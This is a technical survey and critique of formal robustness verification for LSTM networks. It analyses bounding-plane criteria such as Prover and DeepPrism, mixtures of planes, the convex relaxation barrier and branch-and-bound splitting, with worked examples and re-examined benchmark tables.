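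Paulsen and Wang attribute the result to the structure of the gate products. AutoLiRPA bounds the activations first and then their product, much as Cert-RNN-Pre does. This makes the bounds much looser when both factors depend on the same variable, as in the Swish activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$. On an image classifier with that activation, LinSyn raised the certified fraction from 34% to 76%. In $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, the two factors have separate inputs. These inputs are related through the frame and the hidden state, but a plane that must hold on the whole rectangle can't use that relation, so bounding the product directly gains little. LinSyn's planes come close to the smallest possible volume, but on the standard LSTM they certified no more sentences than planes from the simpler decomposition and took 29 times as long.

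## Which pair of planes should be chosen?

Shifting can make a plane with any slopes sound, so a verifier still needs a criterion for choosing among sound planes. Prover searches for planes with a small summed vertical distance to the surface. DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, minimizes a weighted sum of the volume and surface area of the solid between the two planes. On one MNIST network, DeepPrism certified 83% of the images and Prover 45%, both using one lower and one upper plane per gate product.

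### Distance, volume and area

Let the rectangle have centre $(x_c, y_c)$ and half-widths $w_x$ and $w_y$, and write a plane as $P(x,y) = Ax + By + C$, with subscript $l$ for the lower plane and $u$ for the upper one. Prover solves one linear program for each, minimizing

$$
\sum_i \big( f(x_i,y_i) - P_l(x_i,y_i) \big)
\quad\text{and}\quad
\sum_i \big( P_u(x_i,y_i) - f(x_i,y_i) \big)
$$

over its sample points. Lin and colleagues object that solving for the planes separately ignores the relationship between them and so loses precision. They consider the solid that the two planes and the four vertical sides of the rectangle enclose, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is

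$$
V = 4 w_x w_y H, \qquad H = P_u(x_c,y_c) - P_l(x_c,y_c).
$$

A plane can tilt around its centre point without changing this volume. To choose among the tilts, Lin and colleagues add the surface area, which favours a more compact solid. The exact area of the top or bottom face is $4w_xw_y\sqrt{1+A^2+B^2}$, which a linear program can't handle. They replace it with the height differences between each plane's corners and its centre:

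$$
D = \sum_{\text{corners}} \big| P_u - P_u(x_c,y_c) \big| + \sum_{\text{corners}} \big| P_l - P_l(x_c,y_c) \big|.
$$

DeepPrism then minimizes $\alpha H + (1-\alpha) D$ with $\alpha = 0.674$, subject to both planes being sound.

### The joint program splits in two

To test the argument for choosing the planes together, we can write out the criteria. The analysis from here to the experiments follows from the published formulas, but the papers don't contain it, apart from one remark by Lin and colleagues.

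The terms $A(x-x_c)$ and $B(y-y_c)$ cancel over the rectangle, which is why a plane's average height equals its height at the centre:

$$
\iint_R P(x,y)\,dx\,dy = 4 w_x w_y\, P(x_c,y_c).
$$

As the number of samples grows, Prover's two objectives, each divided by the number of samples and multiplied by the rectangle's area, tend to

$$
\iint_R f - 4w_xw_y\,P_l(x_c,y_c)
\quad\text{and}\quad
4w_xw_y\,P_u(x_c,y_c) - \iint_R f.
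$$

Their sum is exactly $V$, since the integral of $f$ cancels. No constraint involves both planes, so the volume is smallest when the lower plane is as high as possible at the centre and the upper plane is as low as possible there. Solving for each plane separately therefore gives the same optimum as solving for both at once.

Ryou and colleagues already aimed for the smallest volume. Lin and colleagues remark that the average distance approaches the centre height as the number of samples grows, but they still credit the volume criterion with a "synergistic relationship" between the planes. The formula contains no such relationship, which would need a condition linking the two planes, such as the equal slopes that a zonotope requires.

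Using the exact centre removes some randomness from the objective, but DeepPrism still has to sample the soundness constraints and may have to shift the planes afterwards.

### The area term is a penalty on slope

The area term doesn't link the planes either. At the four corners, a plane differs from its centre height by $\pm A w_x \pm B w_y$. Since $|a+b| + |a-b| = 2\max(|a|,|b|)$, the four absolute differences add up to

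$$
2\,|Aw_x + Bw_y| + 2\,|Aw_x - Bw_y| = 4\max\big(|A|w_x,\; |B|w_y\big).
$$

Call this maximum $M$. It is the plane's rise from the centre to the edge, in whichever of the two directions is steeper. DeepPrism's program therefore separates into

$$
\min\; \alpha P_u(x_c,y_c) + 4(1-\alpha) M_u
\quad\text{and}\quad
\min\; -\alpha P_l(x_c,y_c) + 4(1-\alpha) M_l,
$$

with one sound plane in each. Compared with Prover's limiting objective, the only new element is a penalty on steep planes.

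This penalty is only a rough proxy for surface area. On a square with half-widths of 1, a plane with slopes 1 and 0 has a smaller area than one with slopes 0.9 and 0.9, but a larger $M$. Lin and colleagues prove only that the area lies between two increasing functions of the penalty, which allows such reversals.

### How strong the penalty is

At a weight of 0.674, the penalty counts almost twice as much per unit as the height, because $D$ adds up eight height differences while $H$ is only one. Dividing the upper plane's objective by 0.674 gives $P_u(x_c,y_c) + 1.93\,M_u$. Lin and colleagues, however, say that this weight slightly favours volume.

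A horizontal upper plane at the surface's highest value is always sound. Tilting it towards the highest point, with a rise of $m$ in both directions, can lower its centre by at most $2m$. At the published weight, the penalty for this tilt is $1.93m$, so the net gain is at most $0.07m$. At a weight of 2/3, only 0.007 lower, the penalty is exactly $2m$. At any weight below 2/3, the best planes are therefore horizontal for every gate product, and the verifier keeps only an interval for each, as in a box.

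Surprisingly, the formula can score loose bounds better than exact ones. Suppose the surface is itself a plane that rises by 0.3 in one direction and by 0.1 in the other. The surface can then serve as both bounding planes, with no gap between them. This pair scores 0.78, where lower is better, while a horizontal pair 0.8 apart scores 0.54. The lowest score, 0.53, goes to a pair that rises by only 0.1 in each direction and leaves a gap of 0.4 at the centre.

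A smooth surface is almost flat on a small rectangle, so halving both sides shrinks the smallest possible gap to about a quarter. The gap under this formula usually shrinks only to about half, so methods that split intervals, like the refinement of Lin and Hong for plain recurrent networks, would gain less from each split with these planes.

The introduction of the DeepPrism paper instead describes the penalty as the upper plane's highest value minus the lower plane's lowest. This equals $H$ plus the rises of both planes in both directions. With the same weight, a unit of rise then carries a penalty of 0.326 and can improve the centre height by up to 1, so the exact plane is chosen in the easy case. The two descriptions lead to very different planes, and Lin and colleagues' released code should show which one produced their results.

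### What a flatter plane gains and loses

The example from the previous section, $g(x,y) = \sigma(x)\,y$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and $y$ in $[1,2]$, shows the trade-off. Suppose verification requires lower bounds on $g$, $g + 0.4x$ and $g - 0.4x$. The extra term could come from another gate that takes the same frame as input. The table compares four sound lower planes.

| Lower plane | Slope in $x$ | Slope in $y$ | Height at centre | Bound on $g$ | Bound on $g+0.4x$ | Bound on $g-0.4x$ |
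|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | −0.131 | −0.131 |
| DeepPrism, main formula | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.538 | 0.269 | −0.131 | 0.138 |
| DeepPrism, formula in the introduction | 0.236 | 0.278 | 0.634 | 0.260 | −0.140 | 0.331 |
| Smallest volume, steeper | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.038 | −0.362 | 0.331 |
| True minimum | – | – | – | 0.269 | −0.131 | 0.331 |

The steeper plane gives a wide interval for $g$ because it drops well below the surface at the corner $(-1,1)$. The wider interval enlarges the rectangle for the next gate product, which makes the planes there looser. The flatter planes avoid this and also pass on less of the error from earlier steps.

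In the last column, the steeper plane is exact. Both $g$ and $0.4x$ increase with $x$, so they partly cancel in $g - 0.4x$, and the steeper plane's slope preserves this relation. The horizontal plane loses it completely, and the plane from DeepPrism's main formula loses much of it. So whether a flatter plane helps depends on the signs of the other terms, which a criterion for a single gate product doesn't take into account.

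The third plane does well in all three columns. It is the flattest plane with the same centre height as the steeper plane, and so leaves the same volume. A mild slope penalty settles such ties without increasing the volume, whereas in Prover the result depends on the random samples. This tie-breaking is a better argument for the area term than the supposed link between the planes, although one rectangle can't show how often it matters.

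A verifier can also narrow its intervals without flattening its planes by adding a supporting box, as RNN-Guard does. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding the box never gives a looser enclosure of an activation than the sloped planes alone. Adding a box to the steeper plane from the table would raise the bound on $g$ to 0.269 and the bound on $g + 0.4x$ to −0.131. The plane would keep the bound on $g - 0.4x$ at 0.331, and all three bounds would be exact.

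### Results on images

Lin and colleagues compared the single-plane versions of Prover and DeepPrism, with RNN-Guard as a second baseline. For MNIST, they drew 100 random test images, skipped those the network misclassified, and counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure. The table lists the certified fractions, in percent, at a perturbation radius of 0.012.

| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
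|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism certified the most images on every network but took 11 to 22% longer than Prover. On networks with 32 units, its gains over Prover ranged from 19 to 39 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 100 images. On the two wider networks the gain was only 7 points, but Prover already certified more than 80% of the images.

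The slope penalty could explain why the gain is so large with seven frames or three layers, since errors pass through more planes in these networks. It explains the first row less well, because that network has only four frames and one layer. Prover's 45% there also looks low, since it is below Prover's figure for two layers, and Lin and colleagues say that certified fractions fall as layers are added. Single-plane Prover followed that pattern in Ryou and colleagues' experiments at a radius of 0.01, with 89% for one layer, 73% for two and 65% for three. They trained their own networks, so the difference doesn't prove an error, but part of the 38-point gain may be specific to the network in the first row.

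The experiment does not include a version of the volume criterion without the area term. According to the derivation, this version should perform about as well as Prover. If it did, the slope penalty would account for the gain. If it performed much better, the cause would have to be sampling noise or some other difference between the implementations.

### Results on speech and text

On Google Speech Commands, DeepPrism and Prover certified almost the same share of recordings: 46% and 44% at −100 decibels, 29% and 28% at −95, 14% each at −90, and 3% each at −80. DeepPrism was about 15% faster here. The table shows the results for the Free Spoken Digit Dataset and the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Each row pairs a noise level for the digits with a radius for the word vectors.

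| Noise / radius | Digits: RNN-Guard | Digits: Prover | Digits: DeepPrism | Reviews: RNN-Guard | Reviews: Prover | Reviews: DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB / 0.05 | 51 | 97 | 97 | 51 | 77 | 84 |
| −95 dB / 0.07 | 39 | 90 | 90 | 39 | 48 | 59 |
| −90 dB / 0.09 | 27 | 86 | 88 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| −85 dB / 0.11 | 11 | 81 | 84 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| −80 dB / 0.13 | 0 | 70 | 72 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

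For spoken digits, DeepPrism gains at most three percentage points over Prover. Prover's 86% and 70% match what Ryou and colleagues report for their single-plane version at the same noise levels, which supports this part of the comparison. On film reviews, the gain reaches 11 points at a radius of 0.07 but is only one point at 0.09. At 0.15, the largest radius tested, DeepPrism certified 2% of the reviews and Prover certified none.

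The gains on speech may be small partly because the audio preprocessing adds error before the signal reaches the LSTM, and better planes for the gate products can't remove that error.

### How the weight was tuned

The choice of weight could be another reason. Lin and colleagues tried every value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the largest average lower bound on the margin. They don't name the inputs or the network they used for this search, and the AAAI conference version of the paper gives the same description. If they tuned the weight on the MNIST test images, the MNIST results overstate what DeepPrism would achieve on new images, and a weight fitted to images might also help less on speech. Tuning on separate images would rule out the first problem.

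Maximizing the average margin is also different from maximizing the certified fraction. Raising an already certified input's margin from 2 to 3 increases the average without certifying any more inputs. Raising a margin from −0.01 to 0.01 certifies another input but barely changes the average.

The third decimal of the weight probably matters little. In the worked example, the main formula gives the same two planes for every weight between 0.667 and 0.8. Below that range, the planes are horizontal and the result doesn't depend on the weight.

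### The repeated RNN-Guard results

RNN-Guard's certified fractions are the same for spoken digits and film reviews: 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0%. Two different tasks, with perturbations measured in different units, are very unlikely to produce the same five numbers. The two identical columns also appear in the AAAI version of the paper.

The running times suggest that the film-review column is the wrong one. Two of its four times, 57.12 and 59.27 seconds, also appear in RNN-Guard's results on Google Speech Commands, so the column overlaps with both speech tables. Its values are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who certified less than 1% of the reviews at a radius of 0.03 for LSTMs with standard training, compared with 51% at 0.05 in this column. Different training or differently scaled word vectors could explain that gap, but not the repeated numbers. Until someone reruns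 the baseline, the film-review results can't support a comparison with RNN-Guard. The comparison between Prover and DeepPrism doesn't depend on this column.

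## How can several planes be combined to prove one input robust?

Distance, volume and area all measure a plane's tightness over its own rectangle, so the tightest plane for a gate product can still give a poor bound on the margin. Prover's refinement computes several sound planes for each product and searches for the mixture that gives the best bound on the margin for the given input.

### Two planes for the toy cell

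The toy cell from Ryou and colleagues shows why a mixture can help. Its input $x$ lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the pre-activations are $x$ for unit 1 and $0.5x+1$ for unit 2, and the verifier has to show that $h_2 - h_1 > 0$. For $h_2 = \sigma(o_2)\tanh(c_2)$, the refinement finds two different lower planes:

$$
P = 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad Q = 0.13\,o_2 + 0.63\,c_2 - 0.17.
$$

Both are sound on the true ranges, with $o_2$ from 0.4 to 1.6 and $c_2$ from 0.23 to 0.77. At the centre of this rectangle, $P$ has height 0.280 and $Q$ has height 0.275, so $P$ leaves slightly less volume under the surface. If we keep the printed planes for the other three products and substitute back to the input, we get

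$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with } P:\quad h_2 - h_1 &\ge -0.036x - 0.057, \\
\text{with } Q:\quad h_2 - h_1 &\ge 0.038x - 0.074.
\end{aligned}
$$

| Lower plane for $h_2$ | Bound at $x=-1.2$ | Bound at $x=1.2$ | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | −0.014 | −0.101 | −0.101 |
| $Q$ | −0.119 | −0.029 | −0.119 |
| 51% $P$, 49% $Q$ | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.065 |

The two planes reach their minima at opposite ends of the input range. An almost equal mixture cancels the terms in $x$ and guarantees a better margin than either plane alone. The minimum of a mixture of linear bounds on the margin is never below the weighted average of their separate minima, and it is higher whenever those minima occur at different inputs.

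### Five candidates and a proof of soundness

Prover computes five candidate planes below each gate product and five above it. In each set, one plane comes from the whole rectangle, as in the single-plane method. For the other four, Prover cuts the rectangle into two triangles along each diagonal in turn and solves the same linear program with sample points from one triangle at a time. A plane fitted to a triangle follows the surface closely there but may be loose elsewhere. Some candidates can coincide. In the toy cell, three of the lower candidates for $h_2$ are $P$ and two are $Q$.

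Each candidate has to be sound over the whole rectangle, even if its samples came from one triangle. Prover ensures this with the shift described earlier. Let $L_0, \dots, L_4$ be the shifted lower candidates for a product $f$, and let the weights $\lambda_k$ be non-negative and add up to 1. Then at every point of the rectangle,

$$
\sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k L_k \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k f \;=\; f.
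$$

The combined plane is therefore sound for every choice of weights. Reversing the inequality proves the same for upper planes. A certificate remains valid even if the search over the weights stops early or finds poor ones.

The weights must not be negative. Ryou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues write only the condition that they add up to 1, which isn't sufficient. With weights of 2 for $P$ and −1 for $Q$, the combined plane has height 0.24 at the corner $(0.4, 0.23)$, where the surface is at 0.14. Prover avoids this problem because it computes the weights with a *softmax*, which turns any five numbers $s_0, \dots, s_4$ into positive weights:

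$$
\lambda_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_0} + \dots + e^{s_4}}.
$$

A mixture of the candidate planes never bounds the product more tightly than the best candidate does. Its height at the centre is the weighted average of the candidates' heights, so its volume is at least the smallest of theirs. Refinement loosens the bounds on individual products somewhat to improve the margin.

### Learning the weights

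Prover treats each wrong class separately. It starts with random numbers $s_k$ between −1 and 1 for every product, computes the weights, and obtains a lower bound on the margin by back-substitution. This computation is differentiable except at isolated points where a coefficient changes sign, so a neural network library can calculate how each $s_k$ affects the bound. Prover then changes the numbers in the direction that raises the bound, which is *gradient ascent*, and repeats this up to 100 times.

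Once the bound is positive, Prover moves on to the next wrong class. If the bound is still not positive after 100 rounds, Prover reports the input as not certified. Different classes can use different weights, because each margin needs its own proof. An MNIST image requires up to nine searches, and a recording from Google Speech Commands up to 34.

For $h_2$ in the toy cell, the learned weights add up to 0.31 for the three copies of $P$ and 0.69 for the two copies of $Q$, which gives

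$$
h_2 \ge 0.10\,o_2 + 0.58\,c_2 - 0.11.
$$

With the other planes unchanged, this plane gives a margin of about −0.09, which is too low to certify the cell and lower than the best mixture's margin in the table. But Prover adjusts the planes for all four products together, and a mixture chosen for the old planes may not work well with the new ones. Ryou and colleagues report that refining the planes for the other products as well raises the bound to 0.01.

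The published settings for Prover's search include a puzzlingly high initial learning rate of 100 for the optimizer Adam, multiplied by 0.98 after each round. Adam's first step changes each number by roughly the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. If some $s_k$ rise by 100 and others fall by 100, the softmax gives practically no weight to the planes whose $s_k$ fell. The gradients for those $s_k$ also become practically zero, so their planes are unlikely to regain weight.

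With the printed settings, the search would therefore discard some planes in its first step and might often end up with only one. The toy cell's weights are spread over both planes, so the search can't have taken such a step in that example.

### What the refinement gained

On a two-layer MNIST network at a perturbation radius of 0.013, Prover certified 39% of the images with single planes and 89% with learned weights. Single planes certified only 73% at a radius of 0.010, so they would need a smaller radius to reach 89%. Learned weights therefore extend the radius at which Prover can certify 89% of the images by at least 30%. On a one-layer network at 0.010, learned weights raised the share only from 89% to 91%, because single planes had left few images uncertified.

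The pattern for spoken digits is similar, and the gain is larger under louder noise. At −70 decibels, learned weights certified about twice as many recordings as single planes did. On HAPT, a dataset of human activities recorded by motion sensors, learned weights certified more inputs at every perturbation size tested.

How the verifier computes each plane also matters less when the weights are learned. Lin and colleagues found that their volume-and-area criterion made little difference once both verifiers combined several planes, which they attribute to the division into regions and the gradient search. In their appendix, however, they describe DeepPrism as ahead of Prover on MNIST in this setting too, with a gap that widens at larger radii. Perhaps good weights compensate for mediocre planes on easy inputs but not on hard ones.

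The search doesn't always find good weights. On Google Speech Commands at −100 decibels, single-plane DeepPrism certified 46% of the recordings. When Lin and colleagues added planes from two triangles, the figure fell to 31%, whichever diagonal they used. On an MNIST network with seven frames, the single-plane version certified 53% of inputs at a radius of 0.012, while the two-triangle version certified 37% at the smaller radius of 0.011.

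More planes should never reduce the certified fraction, because the search could put nearly all the weight on the plane for the whole rectangle and recover the single-plane result. Unless the experiments used different inputs or settings, the search must have missed weights that work. Lin and colleagues refer to Ryou and colleagues for the details of the search, so a learning rate that is too high may be the cause here as well. A simple safeguard would be to try the single plane first and search only if it fails.

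### How good can the weights get?

A linear program gives the answer. It contains every variable of the unrolled network, minimizes the margin, and imposes all the candidate planes as constraints at the same time. Where back-substitution uses one mixture below a product $z$, the program requires

$$
z \ge L_0, \quad z \ge L_1, \quad \dots, \quad z \ge L_4.
$$

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program that assigns a non-negative multiplier to each constraint. If $z$ has a positive coefficient $a$ when back-substitution reaches it, the dual multipliers of its five lower planes add up to $a$. Dividing them by $a$ gives the weights of a mixture, five non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the coefficient is negative, the multipliers belong to the upper planes.

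Any choice of weights therefore corresponds to a point of the dual, so the bound it gives on the margin can't exceed the linear program's minimum. By strong duality, the best weights reach that minimum. This assumes that the program's stored intervals follow from its planes, as they do when the verifier computed them from those planes by back-substitution.

We can check this on the toy cell, keeping one plane for each product except $h_2$. With both $P$ and $Q$ as constraints, the margin has to lie above both lines in $x$. The higher of the two lines is lowest where they cross, at $x \approx 0.23$, where its height is −0.065. This equals the margin from the best mixture.

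Gradient ascent may still stop below the optimum. The coefficient that reaches an early product depends on the weights chosen for later products, so the bound contains products of weights and isn't concave in all of them together. An exact solver would avoid this, but it has to handle every variable and constraint in the unrolled network at once. For ReLU networks, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, note that recent bound-propagation methods solve a problem equivalent to the linear program and run much faster on graphics processors.

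### The convex relaxation barrier

Adding more candidate planes can raise the linear program's minimum, but only to a limit set by each product's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains the product's surface over the rectangle. Every sound plane lies outside this hull or touches it, so no number of planes can give a smaller set.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, call the resulting limit a barrier. They describe one-plane methods such as DeepPoly as greedy ways of solving a relaxed problem in which each nonlinear operation has its own convex enclosure. They also prove that the dual of the original problem, with the exact nonlinear functions, gives the same bound as the best convex enclosures for each layer. Their theorem covers feedforward networks with functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and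 tanh, and they don't treat gate products. But the limit on mixtures of planes follows from linear programming alone, so it applies to LSTMs too.

In the toy cell, we can work out an upper limit on what any planes could achieve. At $x=-1.2$ and $x=1.2$, the pair $(o_2, c_2)$ is at opposite corners of its rectangle, $(0.4, 0.23)$ and $(1.6, 0.77)$. The surface heights at these two corners add up to 0.67, and those at the other two corners to 0.57. For a plane, the two sums must be equal. A sound lower plane can't exceed the smaller sum, so it loses at least 0.10 in total at the two ends of the input range. The exact loss is the product of the ranges of the two factors:

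$$
\big(\sigma(1.6) - \sigma(0.4)\big)\big(\tanh 0.77 - \tanh 0.23\big) \approx 0.10.
$$

The true margins at the two ends are 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.28. After the loss, the two bounds add up to at most 0.18, so the smaller one is at most 0.09. The lower plane for $c_2$ causes a similar loss, which reduces this limit to 0.06.

| Bounds used for the toy cell | Lower bound on the margin |
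|---|---|
| A separate interval for each score | −0.30 |
| One plane per bound | −0.11 |
| Best mixture for $h_2$, other planes unchanged | −0.065 |
| Learned weights for all products | 0.01 |
| Any planes over the same rectangles | At most 0.06 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

The two corners that cause the loss are unreachable. Both $o_2$ and $c_2$ increase with $x$, so no input combines a low value of one with a high value of the other. But the verifier's planes must hold over the whole rectangle, whatever weights are chosen.

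How much this barrier matters in practice depends on the network. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the best layer-wise relaxation exactly for ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The certified radius was only slightly larger than with an existing fast method, and the smallest perturbations their attack found were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius.

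Prover's gains show that single planes for LSTMs can be far from their limit. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment for LSTMs, so it's unclear how much more could be gained from better weights.

### Constraints that relate several neurons

Bounding several neurons jointly is one way past the barrier. If the planes for $h_2$ only had to hold for pairs $(o_2, c_2)$ that some $x$ produces, the lower bound could be exact at both ends of the input range. If the other products were treated the same way, the guaranteed margin would reach the true minimum of 0.10.

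PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) follows this approach by computing approximate convex hulls for small groups of neurons, so its constraints can exclude combinations of values that separate enclosures allow. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the layer's width, so the verifier has to choose which neurons to combine. For an LSTM, natural groups would be products that share a cell state or depend strongly on the same frame.

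*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) encloses one ReLU neuron at a time, but relates the neuron's output to its individual inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. The resulting fast algorithm surpassed the best result possible with single-neuron relaxations that use only the weighted sum. An LSTM version would have to enclose products of two such sums.

### Splitting into cases

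A verifier can also make the rectangles smaller. It divides a variable's interval at a point $p$ and proves the property separately for values at most $p$ and values at least $p$. Every allowed input falls into at least one case, so the two proofs together certify the original input. A plane for one case only has to be sound within that case, whereas a plane fitted to one of Prover's triangles must be sound on the whole rectangle, because the triangles only determine where the sample points lie.

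If we split the toy cell at $x=0$, the unavoidable loss in the lower plane for $h_2$ falls from 0.10 to 0.04 in the lower half and 0.01 in the upper half. The loss falls because it is the product of the two factors' ranges, and both ranges are now smaller. Splitting the input works here because there is only one input variable. Real inputs have hundreds, so verifiers usually split the hidden neurons that contribute most to the looseness. Each split can double the number of cases.

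Lin and Hong apply this method to recurrent networks when plain bound propagation fails. In networks without gates, they look for neurons whose pre-activation interval includes zero and split that interval into a negative and a positive part. They rank the candidate neurons with SHAP, which attributes a network's output to individual variables, here the entries of the hidden states. They keep the five with the largest attributions and process them in time order. The limit of 31 refinements matches a full tree of five successive splits, $1+2+4+8+16$.

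The SHAP scores measure how much a hidden unit influences the score of the correct class. They don't measure how loose its bounds are, so a very influential unit with a narrow interval may rank above a less influential one with a wide interval, even though splitting the less influential unit could improve the margin more. Multiplying each unit's influence by the gap between its bounds would give a ranking closer to the error formula from back-substitution.

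The next table shows how many of 50 inputs Lin and Hong recovered at the radius where the plain verifier first failed. The inputs are CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences and MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes. 16, 32 and 64 are the numbers of hidden units.

| Data | Frames | ReLU, 16 | ReLU, 32 | ReLU, 64 | Tanh, 16 | Tanh, 32 | Tanh, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
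| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Strokes | 30 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Strokes | 35 | 15 | 17 | 6 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| Strokes | 40 | 13 | 17 | 7 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Strokes | 45 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

The plain verifier failed on all 50 inputs in most of these settings and on at least 43 in every one. The number of inputs recovered generally falls as the sequence gets longer, because five candidates are a smaller share of all the neurons that add error. These counts are not certified fractions at a common radius, since each input first fails at its own radius.

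Some of the recoveries may be possible without splitting. Lin and Hong use POPQORN's stricter test, which requires the lower bound on the correct class's score to exceed the upper bound on every rival's score. In their example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its rivals at most 0.21, so certification fails. Directly bounding the difference between the correct class's score and each rival's might give a positive margin.

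### Where to split a smooth function

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU neuron, but for tanh it can be a poor choice. Take the interval $[-1, 2]$ and enclose the curve on each part between the lines that leave the least area:

| Split point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, the midpoint | 0.35 |
| 0.87, the best point | 0.25 |

After a split at zero, one part still runs from 0 to 2, where tanh bends strongly. A split near 0.87 leaves a nearly straight part on the left and a gently curved part on the right. Lin and Hong split tanh neurons at zero in their networks without gates, so the recovered numbers for tanh in the previous table may underestimate what splitting can do.

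For LSTMs, they choose the point that minimizes this area. They argue that the rule never loosens the abstraction, since choosing an endpoint of the interval is the same as not splitting. This proves that the total area can't increase, but not that the margin improves, because lines with less area can still give a worse margin, as with planes $P$ and $Q$.

The results for small LSTMs on MNIST are below. Each entry gives the number of recovered images and the number on which the plain verifier failed.

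| Frames | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong say that recovery peaks at two frames and then declines. The number of failures recovered follows this pattern at most widths, and it peaks at two frames because the plain verifier fails more often there than at one. With 32 units, the share of failures recovered falls steadily as the number of frames grows, from 88% with one frame to 68%, 36% and 16%. With seven frames, most failures remain undecided at every width.

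### Branching on general nonlinearities

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which organizes splitting as a *branch-and-bound* search. If an initial bound fails, GenBaB keeps a list of unresolved cases. It takes one case, splits one neuron's interval, and computes a new bound for each half. It removes the halves with a positive margin and returns the others to the list. GenBaB certifies the input once the list is empty, and fails if time runs out first.

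GenBaB can split any variable that feeds a nonlinear operation. This suits an LSTM because one variable can feed several operations. The cell state $c^{(t)}$ enters $\tanh(c^{(t)})$ at the current step and the product with the forget gate at the next step. Splitting its interval narrows the input range of both operations, so GenBaB adds up their areas or volumes when it looks for the best split point.

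Computing this point at every split would slow the search, so GenBaB computes the best split points in advance for a fine grid of lower and upper limits. It stores them in a table that it reuses for every input to the same network. During verification, it looks up the closest pair of limits, and splits at the midpoint if the table has no valid entry.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Repeating the whole back-substitution for every neuron would take too long, so it reuses linear bounds it has already computed. Its estimate is based on the bound that the verifier needs to improve, whereas Lin and Hong's SHAP ranking is based on the score of the correct class.

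GenBaB also carries more information from a split into the proof. In the case $v \ge p$, Lin and Hong raise the lower limit of $v$ to $p$ and recompute the later intervals, but the final bound still covers inputs that would give $v < p$. GenBaB adds the condition itself through a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $v-p$ is non-negative in this case,

$$
\text{margin} \;\ge\; \text{margin} - \beta\,(v-p).
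$$

The verifier bounds the right side by back-substitution over all allowed inputs. For inputs outside the case, $v-p$ is negative, so the extra term raises the value. A suitable $\beta$ can therefore keep these inputs from determining the minimum. The bound is sound for every $\beta \ge 0$.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on several kinds of network, including LSTMs, and found the largest improvements with strongly nonlinear functions. On a 4×100 feedforward network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. The sine function bends back and forth within a wide interval, so a single pair of lines encloses it very loosely and a few splits help a lot. Sigmoid and tanh bend less, and the error in an LSTM comes from many products and time steps, so we can't infer from this result how much branching would help on a long sequence.

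## Which perturbations can a polyhedral input set describe?

Back-substitution ends with a linear function of the input, which the verifier minimizes over all allowed inputs. In the experiments so far, these inputs formed a norm ball, usually a box. Prover and DeepPrism both start from boxes, so "polyhedral" in the method's name refers to the sets the verifier builds from the input set.

The input set can itself be a polyhedron, with inequalities that relate the input values to each other. This follows from the mathematics of back-substitution. Ryou and colleagues tested a different case on speech, in which the raw input values vary independently within a box and preprocessing then mixes them into a correlated set.

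### Minimizing a linear bound over a polyhedron

Let the vector $d$ list all changes to the input, and let $s \cdot d + k$ be the lower bound on the margin after back-substitution. If the allowed changes satisfy $Ad \le b$, the verifier has to solve the linear program

$$
\min_d\; s \cdot d + k \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ad \le b.
$$

Suppose two successive sensor readings have errors $d_1$ and $d_2$, each within ±0.1, and the errors differ by at most 0.02. If the bound contains $d_1 - d_2$, this term is at least −0.02. A box only guarantees −0.2, because it allows $d_1 = -0.1$ and $d_2 = 0.1$ together. For $3d_1 - 2d_2$, we can split the expression:

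$$
3d_1 - 2d_2 = d_1 + 2(d_1 - d_2) \ge -0.1 - 0.04 = -0.14.
$$

The box gives −0.5. For $d_1 + d_2$, both sets give −0.2, so the extra constraint does not help there. It helps when the coefficients have opposite signs.

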